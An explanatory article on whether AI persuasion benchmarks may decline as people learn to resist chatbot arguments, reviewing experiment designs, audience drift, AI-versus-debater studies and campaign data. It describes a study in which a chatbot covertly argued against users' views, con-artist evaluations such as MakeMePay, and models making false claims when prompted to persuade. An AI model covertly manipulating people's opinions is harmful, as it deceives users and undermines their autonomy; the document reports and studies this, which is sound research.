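# Will persuasion benchmarks decay as audiences learn to resist AI text?

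## What does a persuasion benchmark measure, and how could it decay?

A persuasion benchmark is a repeatable test of how much an AI system changes people's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour. The systems tested are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and regulators have begun to expect them to. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, makers of the most capable models commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*).

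Most AI benchmarks score a model against a fixed answer key, such as the solutions to a set of algebra problems. A persuasion benchmark scores a model by how people respond to its arguments, and those responses can change over time. Someone who has talked with chatbots every day for years may weigh the same chatbot argument differently from someone new to them. The score could therefore fall or rise even if the model stays the same, so it should not be read as a measure of the model alone.

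### The basic experiment

Most tests on human subjects share one design, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a clean example. The researchers asked each persuadee (the person whom a persuader tries to move) to rate a UK policy stance on three 0–100 questions, and took the mean. Software then randomly assigned people either to a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, or to a control group that chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic. Afterwards everyone rated the stance again.

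The persuasive effect is the gap between the two groups at the end:

$$\text{persuasive effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treated}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

where each $\bar{Y}$ is a group's mean rating after the conversation.

Suppose three people talk with a persuasive chatbot and three others serve as controls. The first group's scores start at 30, 40 and 50, a mean of 40, and end at 45, 48 and 60, a mean of 51. The controls start at 35, 40 and 45, also a mean of 40, and end at 36, 43 and 47, a mean of 42. The treated group's mean rose by 11 points, but the controls' mean rose by 2 without anyone trying to persuade them, perhaps because answering a question twice made them think about it, or because they guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two final means, 51 − 42 = 9 points.

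In a real sample, the two groups never start with exactly the same average rating, so researchers use the first rating to correct for the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues do this with a regression that includes each person's starting attitude. The first rating can also determine which side the AI argues. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had the AI argue for a claim if the participant started at 50 or below and against it otherwise. They then multiplied each person's change by +1 or −1 so that movement towards the AI's side always counted as positive. Without that step, rises in ratings among people who heard arguments for a claim would cancel out falls among people who heard arguments against one.

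Persuasion results also need to be compared in the same units. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the effect of one chatbot conversation about universal basic income as 0.36 standard deviations, as 0.49 points on a five-point scale, and as 21 percentage points when one of the questions is treated as a yes-or-no vote. A reader who compared one year's percentage points with another year's scale points could mistake the difference in units for a steep decline in persuasion.

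### Who plays the audience

The most direct kind of benchmark uses a live panel. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, recruited 19,145 people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. In two experiments, in August and November 2025, participants either talked with one of seven models about the minimum wage or college tuition for immigrants, or went into a placebo group, which mostly watched an unrelated video. One further group watched a campaign advertisement with a human speaker, which gave the chatbots something to beat. (They beat it.)

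That study also shows how much a score depends on the panel. A technical fault blanked out the human advertisement on the minimum wage, so Chen and colleagues used a result from their own earlier experiment, in which the advertisement had moved opinion by 9.7 percentage points. The earlier participants differed a little from the new ones in age, party and policy views. When the researchers reweighted the old sample to resemble the new one, the estimate fell to 5.9 points, a drop of about two-fifths without anyone learning to resist the advertisement. The reweighting covered ten traits but did not include familiarity with chatbots.

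In early 2025, OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* described a cheaper test built on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. OpenAI collected posts along with persuasive human replies, prompted its models to reply to the same posts, and had human evaluators grade the replies from 1 to 5. A model's percentile score is the chance that a randomly chosen reply from the model earns a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI's models scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

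The evaluators in that test judge how persuasive a reply looks, which can differ a good deal from how it affects the person who holds the opinion. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) compares two results for GPT-4o. The model scored at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's test and at the 98th in a covert experiment that Zurich researchers ran on the real forum. The accounts in the experiment also used invented life stories, so the audience was not the only difference. If evaluators grow stricter about all the arguments they read, human and machine grades drop together and the percentile hardly moves. It would fall only if they grew stricter about machine-written text in particular.

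The cheapest tests use no human participants. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and a fixed copy of GPT-4o plays the mark, who has just received $100. The score records how often the mark pays and how much. In other tests, a model judges a written argument. Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted nine automated methods to a common set-up and ran them on the same fifteen models. They used one dated snapshot of GPT-4.1-mini whenever a method had to simulate the person being persuaded, and one snapshot of GPT-4o whenever it needed a judge. Seven different models came first on at least one method. For the eight methods that gave stable results, the average rank correlation between methods was 0.25 across all the models and zero across the five most advanced, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

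A frozen model used as a simulated persuadee can't learn to resist AI text. A benchmark that uses one therefore can't decay for that reason, and it can't show whether the public has become more resistant. If the developer later replaces the persuadee with a newer model, the whole audience changes at once. Simulated persuadees may also not resemble people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) found only slight agreement between eight models' guesses about which ChangeMyView replies had changed the original posters' minds and the posters' own verdicts.

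### Audience drift

It helps to write the score as a function of three things:

$$S = f(M, A_t, C)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $A_t$ is the audience at date $t$, and $C$ is the setting: the topic, the model's instructions, the length of the conversation, what participants know about their partner, and the wording of the final question.

The setting alone can outweigh all other factors. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service and had 3,160 people use it for ordinary tasks. For eight weeks, the assistant covertly argued against some users' views on universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. That moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation with other users of the same service. Openings were rare, and the subject never came up for 40% of the covert group. Smaller changes also matter. When Hackenburg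 and colleagues limited their AI persuaders to a human debater's message length and typing speed, the effect shrank by 4.2 points.

Audience drift is a change over calendar time in how people respond to the same model in the same test:

$$\text{drift} = f(M, A_{t_2}, C) - f(M, A_{t_1}, C)$$

Suppose a model moves people by 10 points in 2026. In 2028, a researcher runs the same model with the same script on a comparable sample and gets 7, a drift of −3. Developers have little reason to run that comparison, because they want to know about their newest model, and they test it on whoever the panel supplies that month. If a new model in 2028 would have scored 13 with the 2026 audience, but the audience has since become 3 points harder to move, it scores 10. The published scores are then the same in both years, and the models would appear to have stopped improving.

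Even when the same model is tested twice, a change in the experiment can easily spoil the comparison. Chen, Kalla and Le tested xAI's Grok 4 in both of their experiments, and its effect on minimum-wage opinion was 12.7 percentage points in August 2025 and 10.7 in November. The drop is not clear evidence of decay, because the chatbot's task also changed. In August it argued against a higher minimum wage with everybody, and in November it argued against whichever view the participant held. The gap is also little more than one standard error, so chance could easily account for it.

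Drift can be positive or zero as well as negative. Familiarity may increase trust. Users' trust in Velez and colleagues' chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the four weeks before the persuasion began. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) suggests that a chatbot's persuasive effect may have grown during a four-week experiment in which it corrected people's false beliefs. Neither result is strong evidence of upward drift, because both studies followed the same people for weeks, whereas drift concerns comparable samples at different dates. Higher trust also didn't visibly increase persuasion in the first study, where weekly estimates of the covert effect stayed near zero with no clear upward trend.

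### Other reasons for a score to move

Four other things are easy to confuse with drift.

Persistence is the share of a person's opinion change that remains weeks or months later. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months and found that about 14% of the AI's effect remained. Drift is the change in the effect between earlier and later groups of new participants. If each year's recruits move by 10 points but lose most of that change by the following spring, persistence is low and drift is zero.

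A persuasion score also depends on how far people can still move. Someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by 10 at most. In the same experiments, AI persuaders outperformed human ones by 8.7 points among people with relatively low initial agreement (the 25th percentile) and by 3.7 points among those with relatively high agreement (the 75th). The researchers think this limit may partly explain the difference. If public opinion moves towards the position a benchmark argues for, the score will therefore shrink even if nobody has become more resistant. One remedy is to divide each person's movement by the distance still available, so that going from 60 to 70 counts as a quarter of the way to 100. Only one of the nine automated methods that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared makes this kind of correction.

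When test data leaks into a model's training data, scores usually rise. ChangeMyView is a public forum, so a later model may have been trained on the test posts and the winning replies. That would raise its score without any change in the audience. Hackenburg and colleagues released only a few example transcripts of their conversations, partly because transcripts labeled with their outcomes could be used to train persuasive models.

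Finally, a model may refuse to persuade. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of MakeMeSay, a game in which the persuader must trick its partner into saying a codeword, and scored zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, when instructed to argue for false claims, corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. In the paragraphs where it argued as instructed, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that these scores combine the ability to persuade with the willingness to do it. More safety training could therefore lower scores in a way that looks much like audiences becoming more resistant.

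### The self-limiting hypothesis

The case for downward drift rests on a suggestion Hackenburg and colleagues make near the end of their paper that AI persuasion might limit itself if people come to reject or dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated. They call the evidence for this weak so far, and cite a finding that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Some arithmetic shows what the hypothesis needs. Let $E$ be the effect a model would have if nobody recognised it as a machine, $r$ the share of people who do recognise it, and $d$ the discount, meaning the proportion by which recognition reduces the effect. If everyone else responds in full,

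$$S = E(1 - rd)$$

If $E$ is 10 points, half the audience recognises the text as AI-written, and those people discount it by 40%, the score is 8. If the score is still 8 five years later, there has been no drift, even though people were discounting AI text all along. Decay requires recognition ($r$) or the discount ($d$) to grow. If recognition rises from 50% to 90% and the discount stays at 40%, the score drops to 6.4. But if the discount is zero, the score stays at 10 even when everyone recognises the text, which is why the labelling result counts against the hypothesis.

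The same change in the public could also show up in one benchmark but not another. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI, so the measured persuasion could fall if people got better at recognizing AI. In the sample conversation that Chen, Kalla and Le print, the chatbot opens by introducing itself as an AI designed to persuade. Nearly everyone in a conversation like that knows from the first line that they are talking to an AI, so the effect could shrink only if people came to discount what an AI says more heavily.

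A benchmark might also fail to detect resistance. People who dislike arguing with a chatbot can close the window or never open it, and outside a paid survey many presumably do. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their participants chose to take part, and that people who would not opt into such conversations may respond differently. If wary people stop signing up for these studies, the remaining participants will be those still willing to listen, and scores could hold steady while the wider public becomes much harder to persuade.

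## How persuasive is AI in tests and outside them?

In paid experiments, a few minutes of text conversation with a recent AI model moves political opinions by roughly 9 to 14 points on a 0–100 scale, and the best models beat expert human persuaders at this task. Outside experiments, researchers have found little sign of influence that large. Most people outside experiments never have such a conversation, so this finding doesn't show that the public has learned to resist AI.

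### How the models overtook people

AI's lead over humans in persuasion is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that tested language models directly against human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in all. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single written message instead of a conversation, so the average is a useful record of earlier models but a poor guide to those of 2026.

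*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, run between December 2024 and May 2025. The conversations lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message the same model wrote, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

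The researchers found that larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Post-training, the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, could matter more. Two releases of GPT-4o that had different post-training but were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The team then tried post-training for persuasion. They trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 release of GPT-4o. The largest gain from post-training was 51%. Models that companies had already tuned heavily gained much less, about 0.6 points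 on average.

The researchers also compared eight prompts. The best, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, produced a 10.6-point effect, 27% more than the 8.3 points from a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human campaigners think highly of, such as reframing an argument around the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. With the best combination of model, training and prompt, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who were initially opposed.

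A change of prompt alone, worth more than two points here, could hide or mimic a drift of the same size.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used the fact-heavy prompt on newer models and compared them with increasingly skilled people. Across four studies, the models and their human opponents tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The first opponents were ordinary online workers, and the second group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 workers who had competed in a three-week persuasion tournament. The other opponents were 56 elite debaters and 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. The debaters included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

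| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The two columns add up to about 13 points for the AI, or nearly 14 in the study with the coached debaters. The researchers also estimated each human's effect individually, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's average.

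Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily be chance.

Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the gap between it and the coached debaters closed completely.

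Scores rose between the two sets of experiments, from 10.6 points with the fact-heavy prompt to 13 or more. The later experiments used newer models and different issues, so we can't tell from the rise whether the audience changed.

### The number of claims

The tie suggests that AI is more persuasive because it makes more claims. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That fit used the logarithm of the number, so going from 5 claims to 10 was associated with the same gain as going from 10 to 20. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between human and AI persuaders. In the earlier experiments, too, each extra claim was associated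 with a gain of about 0.3 points.

The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims by itself. The speed limit also made the AI's messages shorter and slower, and any of those changes could have made it less persuasive. But persuadees' ratings did change as the explanation predicts. Their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by only slightly more than half as much.

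The people being persuaded also rated the slowed-down AI 7.5 points more human-like than the one that gave long, instant replies, but it persuaded them less. If the long, instant replies made people suspicious, that suspicion reduced persuasion by less than the extra material increased it.

How audiences could come to resist AI persuasion depends on why claims persuade people, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not settle. The effects of more claims may simply add up, or more claims may raise the odds that one of them is convincing. Or people may treat a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case, in which case they could learn fairly quickly that chatbots can produce long lists easily. If people are persuaded by individual claims, they would need to become better at judging them, and so far they are bad at it. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated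 to whether persuadees thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

The persuasive set-ups were often inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, the fact-heavy prompt cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 release of GPT-4o. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

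### Real money, small sums

The last of the 2026 studies measured donations because a survey rating costs participants nothing. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm, which had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI raised it by about 21p.

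Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, thinks the study overstates AI's advantage, because giving away a few pence of a survey bonus may have little to do with real donations. The study does seem to overstate the size of the effect, since signing up for a monthly direct debit is a different decision, and the canvassers had to type their case to people who couldn't see or hear them. But it does show that AI's advantage extends beyond the answers people give on an opinion scale.

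### What is left months later

Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 people from the three opinion studies to rate the issues again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation study, the researchers gave its participants another £1 and detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

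Much of the effect may fade early. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The two results don't form a single curve because the models and issues differed, but in both, less than half of the original change remained.

Some of the original change was probably real, because 1.9 points of it remained the following summer, when people who had only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep it up. But a persuader who wants a lasting effect would need to return to the subject, and a chatbot that someone uses every day seems well placed to do that.

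### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

The covert experiment by Velez and colleagues is the most realistic test of that possibility so far. They recruited 4,423 users for their chatbot service by emailing almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Another 1,106 had the normal assistant throughout. The remaining 632 also had the normal assistant, then had one openly persuasive conversation in the final survey.

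The secret instructions let the assistant raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The researchers picked the topic because it could come up in talk about jobs, money or automation, and because few people had firm views on it.

Even so, basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. This increased the share to 60% by the end, but the assistant still raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

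The covert campaign had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. In a yes-or-no vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have gained 1 percentage point, which could well be chance, while the open conversation would have gained 21.

Low exposure explains part of this difference. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimate for the people it reached:

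$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations}$$

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The rest of the gap is most likely because a passing remark is a weak argument. The sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words in covert conversations, compared with 212 in open ones. The delay before the final survey probably mattered too. Among people who had an opening for the subject within a day of that survey, the estimate for those reached was 0.14, although the researchers caution that people's own behaviour determined who was in this group.

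More exposure did not clearly increase persuasion. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject could come up. The third of people with the most predicted opportunities had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest. The first group's opinions shifted no more than the second's.

Compared with the control group, the covert group was more likely to say the service was trying to persuade them (by 0.128 standard deviations) and that it felt biased (by 0.120). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.113 on each question), but their trust and their actual use during the eight weeks were about the same as the control group's. The backlash was small, though a company pushing harder would probably provoke more of it.

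In the study's pilot on Prolific, an open conversation about basic income moved people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. Voters in the main experiment, who had by then used the chatbot for twelve weeks, moved by only 0.36. Learned resistance could explain the smaller effect, but so could differences in where the two groups came from and how the researchers recruited them. All the voters in the comparison had used the service, so the study could not compare them with voters who were new to it.

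The experiment could overstate or understate how well covert persuasion works in normal use. It paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week, and it concerned an issue on which opinion should be easy to shift. Both probably made covert persuasion easier than usual. But a determined company could write bolder instructions, train a model specifically to persuade, or slant its sources, and participants knew when they agreed to the study that they might meet persuasive material.

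### The 2026 campaigns

The same year, several American campaigns used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters, a format close to the one in which models beat debaters. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes one such effort on behalf of Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate. The organisers texted more than 1.1 million voters and got replies from a little over 10,000, or about 1%. Taylor won easily, but there was no control group, so nobody knows whether the chatbot helped.

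NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, from July 2026, gives figures from Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting. It had sent 2.5 million messages that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. The company put the response rate at 5–10%, which seems inconsistent with those totals unless it sent several messages to each person or didn't count every reply as a conversation. Of those who responded, 10–20% exchanged ten or more texts.

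In October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number of campaigns were trying AI-powered texts. One campaign got a response from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, a figure that *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites from the report. Of those who responded, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Tadepalli sees these numbers as part of a wider pattern in which AI persuades people in studies but has not visibly done so elsewhere. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that and lost badly. If the advertisements had won people over late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have also done poorly. None of the five in OpenAI's first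 report on such operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, and many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A poll would already count anyone an advertisement had persuaded before the interview, and a four-point polling miss has many possible causes that could hide a small effect. An AI-generated advertisement also can't respond to people, so its failure is weak evidence about persuasion in conversation. OpenAI has published these reports since 2024, so the first one predates the models that beat the debaters. The texting figures are more relevant, but they measure how many people replied, not how many of those people changed their minds.

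Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reaches a similar view. Simon accepts that models are persuasive but argues that getting anyone's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites a cost estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that supports this. Once they included the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter with AI cost $48 to $75, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is modest, given that AI arguments cost almost nothing to produce.

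Linch draws a stronger conclusion, placing current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion overall. This is partly because Linch defines persuasion to include capturing attention and building relationships. By that definition, a model that nobody listens to is a mediocre persuader, whereas Simon would consider it a good persuader with a poor audience. A benchmark that pays people to listen measures something closer to Simon's idea of persuasion.

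### Why the gap doesn't show resistance

A conversational benchmark starts after the hardest part is over. The participant has already agreed to talk, and will probably stay for several minutes. A campaign has to achieve that first, and a simple calculation shows how much it costs. Let $p$ be the share of targeted people who reply, $q$ the share of those who stay for a proper conversation, and $E$ the effect of that conversation. If everyone else is unmoved,

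$$\text{average shift} = p \times q \times E$$

With the 1.7% reply rate, 15% of repliers staying, and an effect of 10 points, the average shift among the people the campaign targeted is 0.017 × 0.15 × 10, or about 0.03 points. In a benchmark, $p$ and $q$ are both close to 1, so the same model scores about 10. This gap appears even though nobody in the example has learned to resist AI text.

By the same calculation, election results would be a poor place to look for drift. If audiences became twice as resistant, so that $E$ fell from 10 to 5, the average shift would fall from about 0.03 points to about 0.01, and no poll or vote count could detect the difference.

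In their 2025 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues doubted that people would choose to sit through long, demanding political discussions outside a survey. Usage data suggests that few do. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for one week in September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude. On Velez and colleagues' own service, the midterms accounted for 0.7%. They add that the people who do raise politics with a chatbot are likely to be the most politically engaged, whose views are usually the hardest to change.

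Suspicion doesn't explain the gap in their experiment either. People rated the open conversation as more likely than a control chat to be an attempt to persuade them, by 1.55 standard deviations, while the covert group's rating of the service rose by only 0.128. Yet the open conversation had ten times the effect. This shows only that suspicion didn't cancel the effect of a sustained argument, not that it is harmless, because the open conversation was also longer and more focused.

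Learned resistance could already be contributing to the low reply rate. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democratic campaigns use technology, told NPR that political texting used to work until campaigns overdid it. If so, voters have learned to ignore campaign texts, but they would mostly have learned this from human campaigners. Even with the new systems, a person almost always writes the opening message, and the AI takes over only after someone replies. A voter who deletes that first text hasn't seen an AI's argument. The habit could keep AI persuasion weak in practice for years without affecting benchmark scores, because benchmark participants are paid to answer.

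## How do people learn to resist persuasion?

People learn to resist persuasion partly through experience, as when a voter who has received campaign texts before deletes a new one unread. Consumer psychologists were studying this kind of learning long before chatbots, and much of their work starts from a model that Friestad and Wright (1994) developed for advertising and selling in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*. Most earlier theories focused on the message and how carefully people processed it. Friestad and Wright objected that those theories left out what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to cope with them.

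### Three kinds of knowledge

In the model, a person facing a persuasion attempt draws on three kinds of knowledge. For a car buyer, topic knowledge covers the car, such as its reliability and usual price. Agent knowledge covers the particular dealer, including the dealer's reputation and what the dealer gains from a sale. Persuasion knowledge covers the tactics sellers use in general, how they work, whether they are fair, and how a buyer can respond.

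Each kind of knowledge affects how people use the others. A buyer who knows little about cars can't judge the car, so they judge the pitch. A buyer has reason to think harder about a dealer who is unfamiliar, or a familiar one who tries something new. A buyer who knows the usual price can catch a false claim, and learn from it about the dealer and about sales pitches.

Friestad and Wright use "coping" to mean staying in control of the encounter and getting what one wants from it, which doesn't have to involve resisting. A car buyer might want an accurate view of the car or the dealer, and can recognise every tactic and still buy the car because it is a good one. So a public that knew a great deal about persuasion could still change its mind in response to good arguments.

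People build up persuasion knowledge from their own encounters with persuasion, from watching other people's, and from what their culture teaches them about salespeople. Marketers keep inventing tactics, so the learning continues through adulthood. Chen Xing points out in *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)* that some research findings may hold only for their own period, because a tactic's effect depends on how many people already know it. Persuasion benchmarks could go out of date for the same reason.

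### How a remark becomes a tactic

Once people come to see an action as a tactic, they respond to it differently. Friestad and Wright call this a change of meaning. Suppose a car dealer tells a first-time buyer that another customer is coming to see the same car. The buyer thinks the car is in demand and hurries to decide. Later, a friend mentions hearing the same line at a different dealership. The next time a dealer says it, the buyer takes it as an attempt to rush them.

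A little probability shows why the remark loses its force. Let $B$ mean that another customer really exists and $R$ that the dealer makes the remark. Then

$$P(B \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(R \mid B)\,P(B) + P(R \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)}$$

Say the buyer first thinks there is a 30% chance of a rival customer, and believes that dealers make the remark 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it isn't. Hearing it raises the buyer's estimate to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or 79%. If the buyer learns that dealers make the remark 90% of the time whether or not it is true, the estimate stays at 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.63), or 30%.

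This calculation is only an illustration. A real buyer may also think worse of the dealer and start to doubt the claims about mileage and servicing.

### When people use what they know

People don't always use their persuasion knowledge when it would help them. According to the online chapter *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that how readily a persuasive motive comes to mind and how much mental capacity people have free both affect whether they infer that motive.

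A shop assistant's praise for a jacket is easier to explain as a sales tactic while the customer is still deciding than after the customer has paid. Noticing flattery also takes attention, and the customer is busy checking the fit, working out the price and keeping up a conversation. A friend who is only watching has more attention to spare and may notice it first.

Both conditions can be hard to meet in a conversation with a chatbot. Most people's earlier chats were about getting help, and a chatbot earns no visible commission, so they may not think of a persuasive motive. They also have to read long messages and think of replies. Reducing that load may partly explain why Hackenburg and colleagues' AI became less persuasive when they limited it to shorter, slower messages, although the drop in the number of claims could explain the whole change. Text does give people one advantage, because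 it stays on the screen while they think, unlike a salesperson's speech.

### What a warning does

If people often fail to resist because the persuader's motive doesn't occur to them, telling them about it beforehand should help. *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined decades of experiments on such warnings. In 17 comparisons, people read or heard a message that contradicted their views, either with or without a warning first. The warned group ended up 0.38 standard deviations further from the message's position (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.48), and the difference was in this direction in 16 of the 17 comparisons.

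The effects behind that average differed greatly between topics. Six experiments compared a topic that mattered a great deal to participants with one that mattered less. In several of them, researchers told students about an unwelcome university policy, such as compulsory final-year exams, that would start either very soon or in the distant future. Warnings produced 0.92 standard deviations of resistance when the topic mattered more and 0.01 when it mattered less.

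People seem to need time and attention to turn a warning into resistance. In three experiments, participants did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the resistance disappeared. In three others, participants wrote down their thoughts during that gap, and the resistance averaged 0.64 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn conclude that a warning works mainly by prompting people to think of arguments for their own side. If the resistance came from an automatic dislike of being told what to think, the unrelated task probably wouldn't have removed it. Warnings that mentioned an intent to persuade also worked about as well as ones that gave only the topic and the position, when such a dislike should have made them work better.

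Warned people still moved somewhat. In the seven studies that included a group with neither warning nor message, the people who got both ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the message's position than that group. Adding the 0.38 that the warning removed gives an unwarned effect of about 0.59, so the discount would be

$$\frac{0.38}{0.59} \approx 64\%$$

This estimate is very rough because the two averages come from different sets of studies, and the 0.21 is no longer distinguishable from zero once the calculation allows for real differences between studies. The estimate is in the same range as recent results for AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) both found that information about persuasive intent removed about half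 of the effect.

Warnings can also temporarily shift people towards the message. When researchers asked for people's opinions after the warning but before the message, those opinions had already moved 0.37 standard deviations towards the position they expected to hear. The shift was 0.71 when they expected to hear from an expert and about zero when they expected a peer. Wood and Quinn think people agree early so that they won't feel gullible later. When researchers told participants that the message had been cancelled, most of the shift vanished. If participants in a persuasion benchmark give their first rating after hearing that they are about to meet a very persuasive AI, some may already have moved towards its position, and the measured change will be too small.

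Wood and Quinn also found that later studies reported stronger resistance after a warning, by about 0.015 standard deviations per year of publication. Over thirty years that would add up to 0.45, more than the average effect. This is weak evidence that audiences became more resistant, because the trend comes from 17 comparisons that used different messages and topics, and it did not appear in the studies that measured opinion before the message. The trend is also only in the effect of a warning, so people without one could have been just as easy to persuade in the 1990s as in the 1960s.

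### When recognising a tactic raises trust

In most experiments, people who think about a marketer's tactics resist more and judge the marketer less favourably. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (Eisend and Tarrahi, 2021), a meta-analysis of research on the persuasion knowledge model, reports this pattern but also finds that results vary considerably. Labels on paid content also lower people's opinions of the brand, according to *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content*, in which Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined 61 papers.

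Some of the variation may come from the tactics. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) found in four studies that thinking about persuasion can make a persuader more credible. When the persuader used a credible tactic, people who drew on their persuasion knowledge judged both the persuader and the product more favourably.

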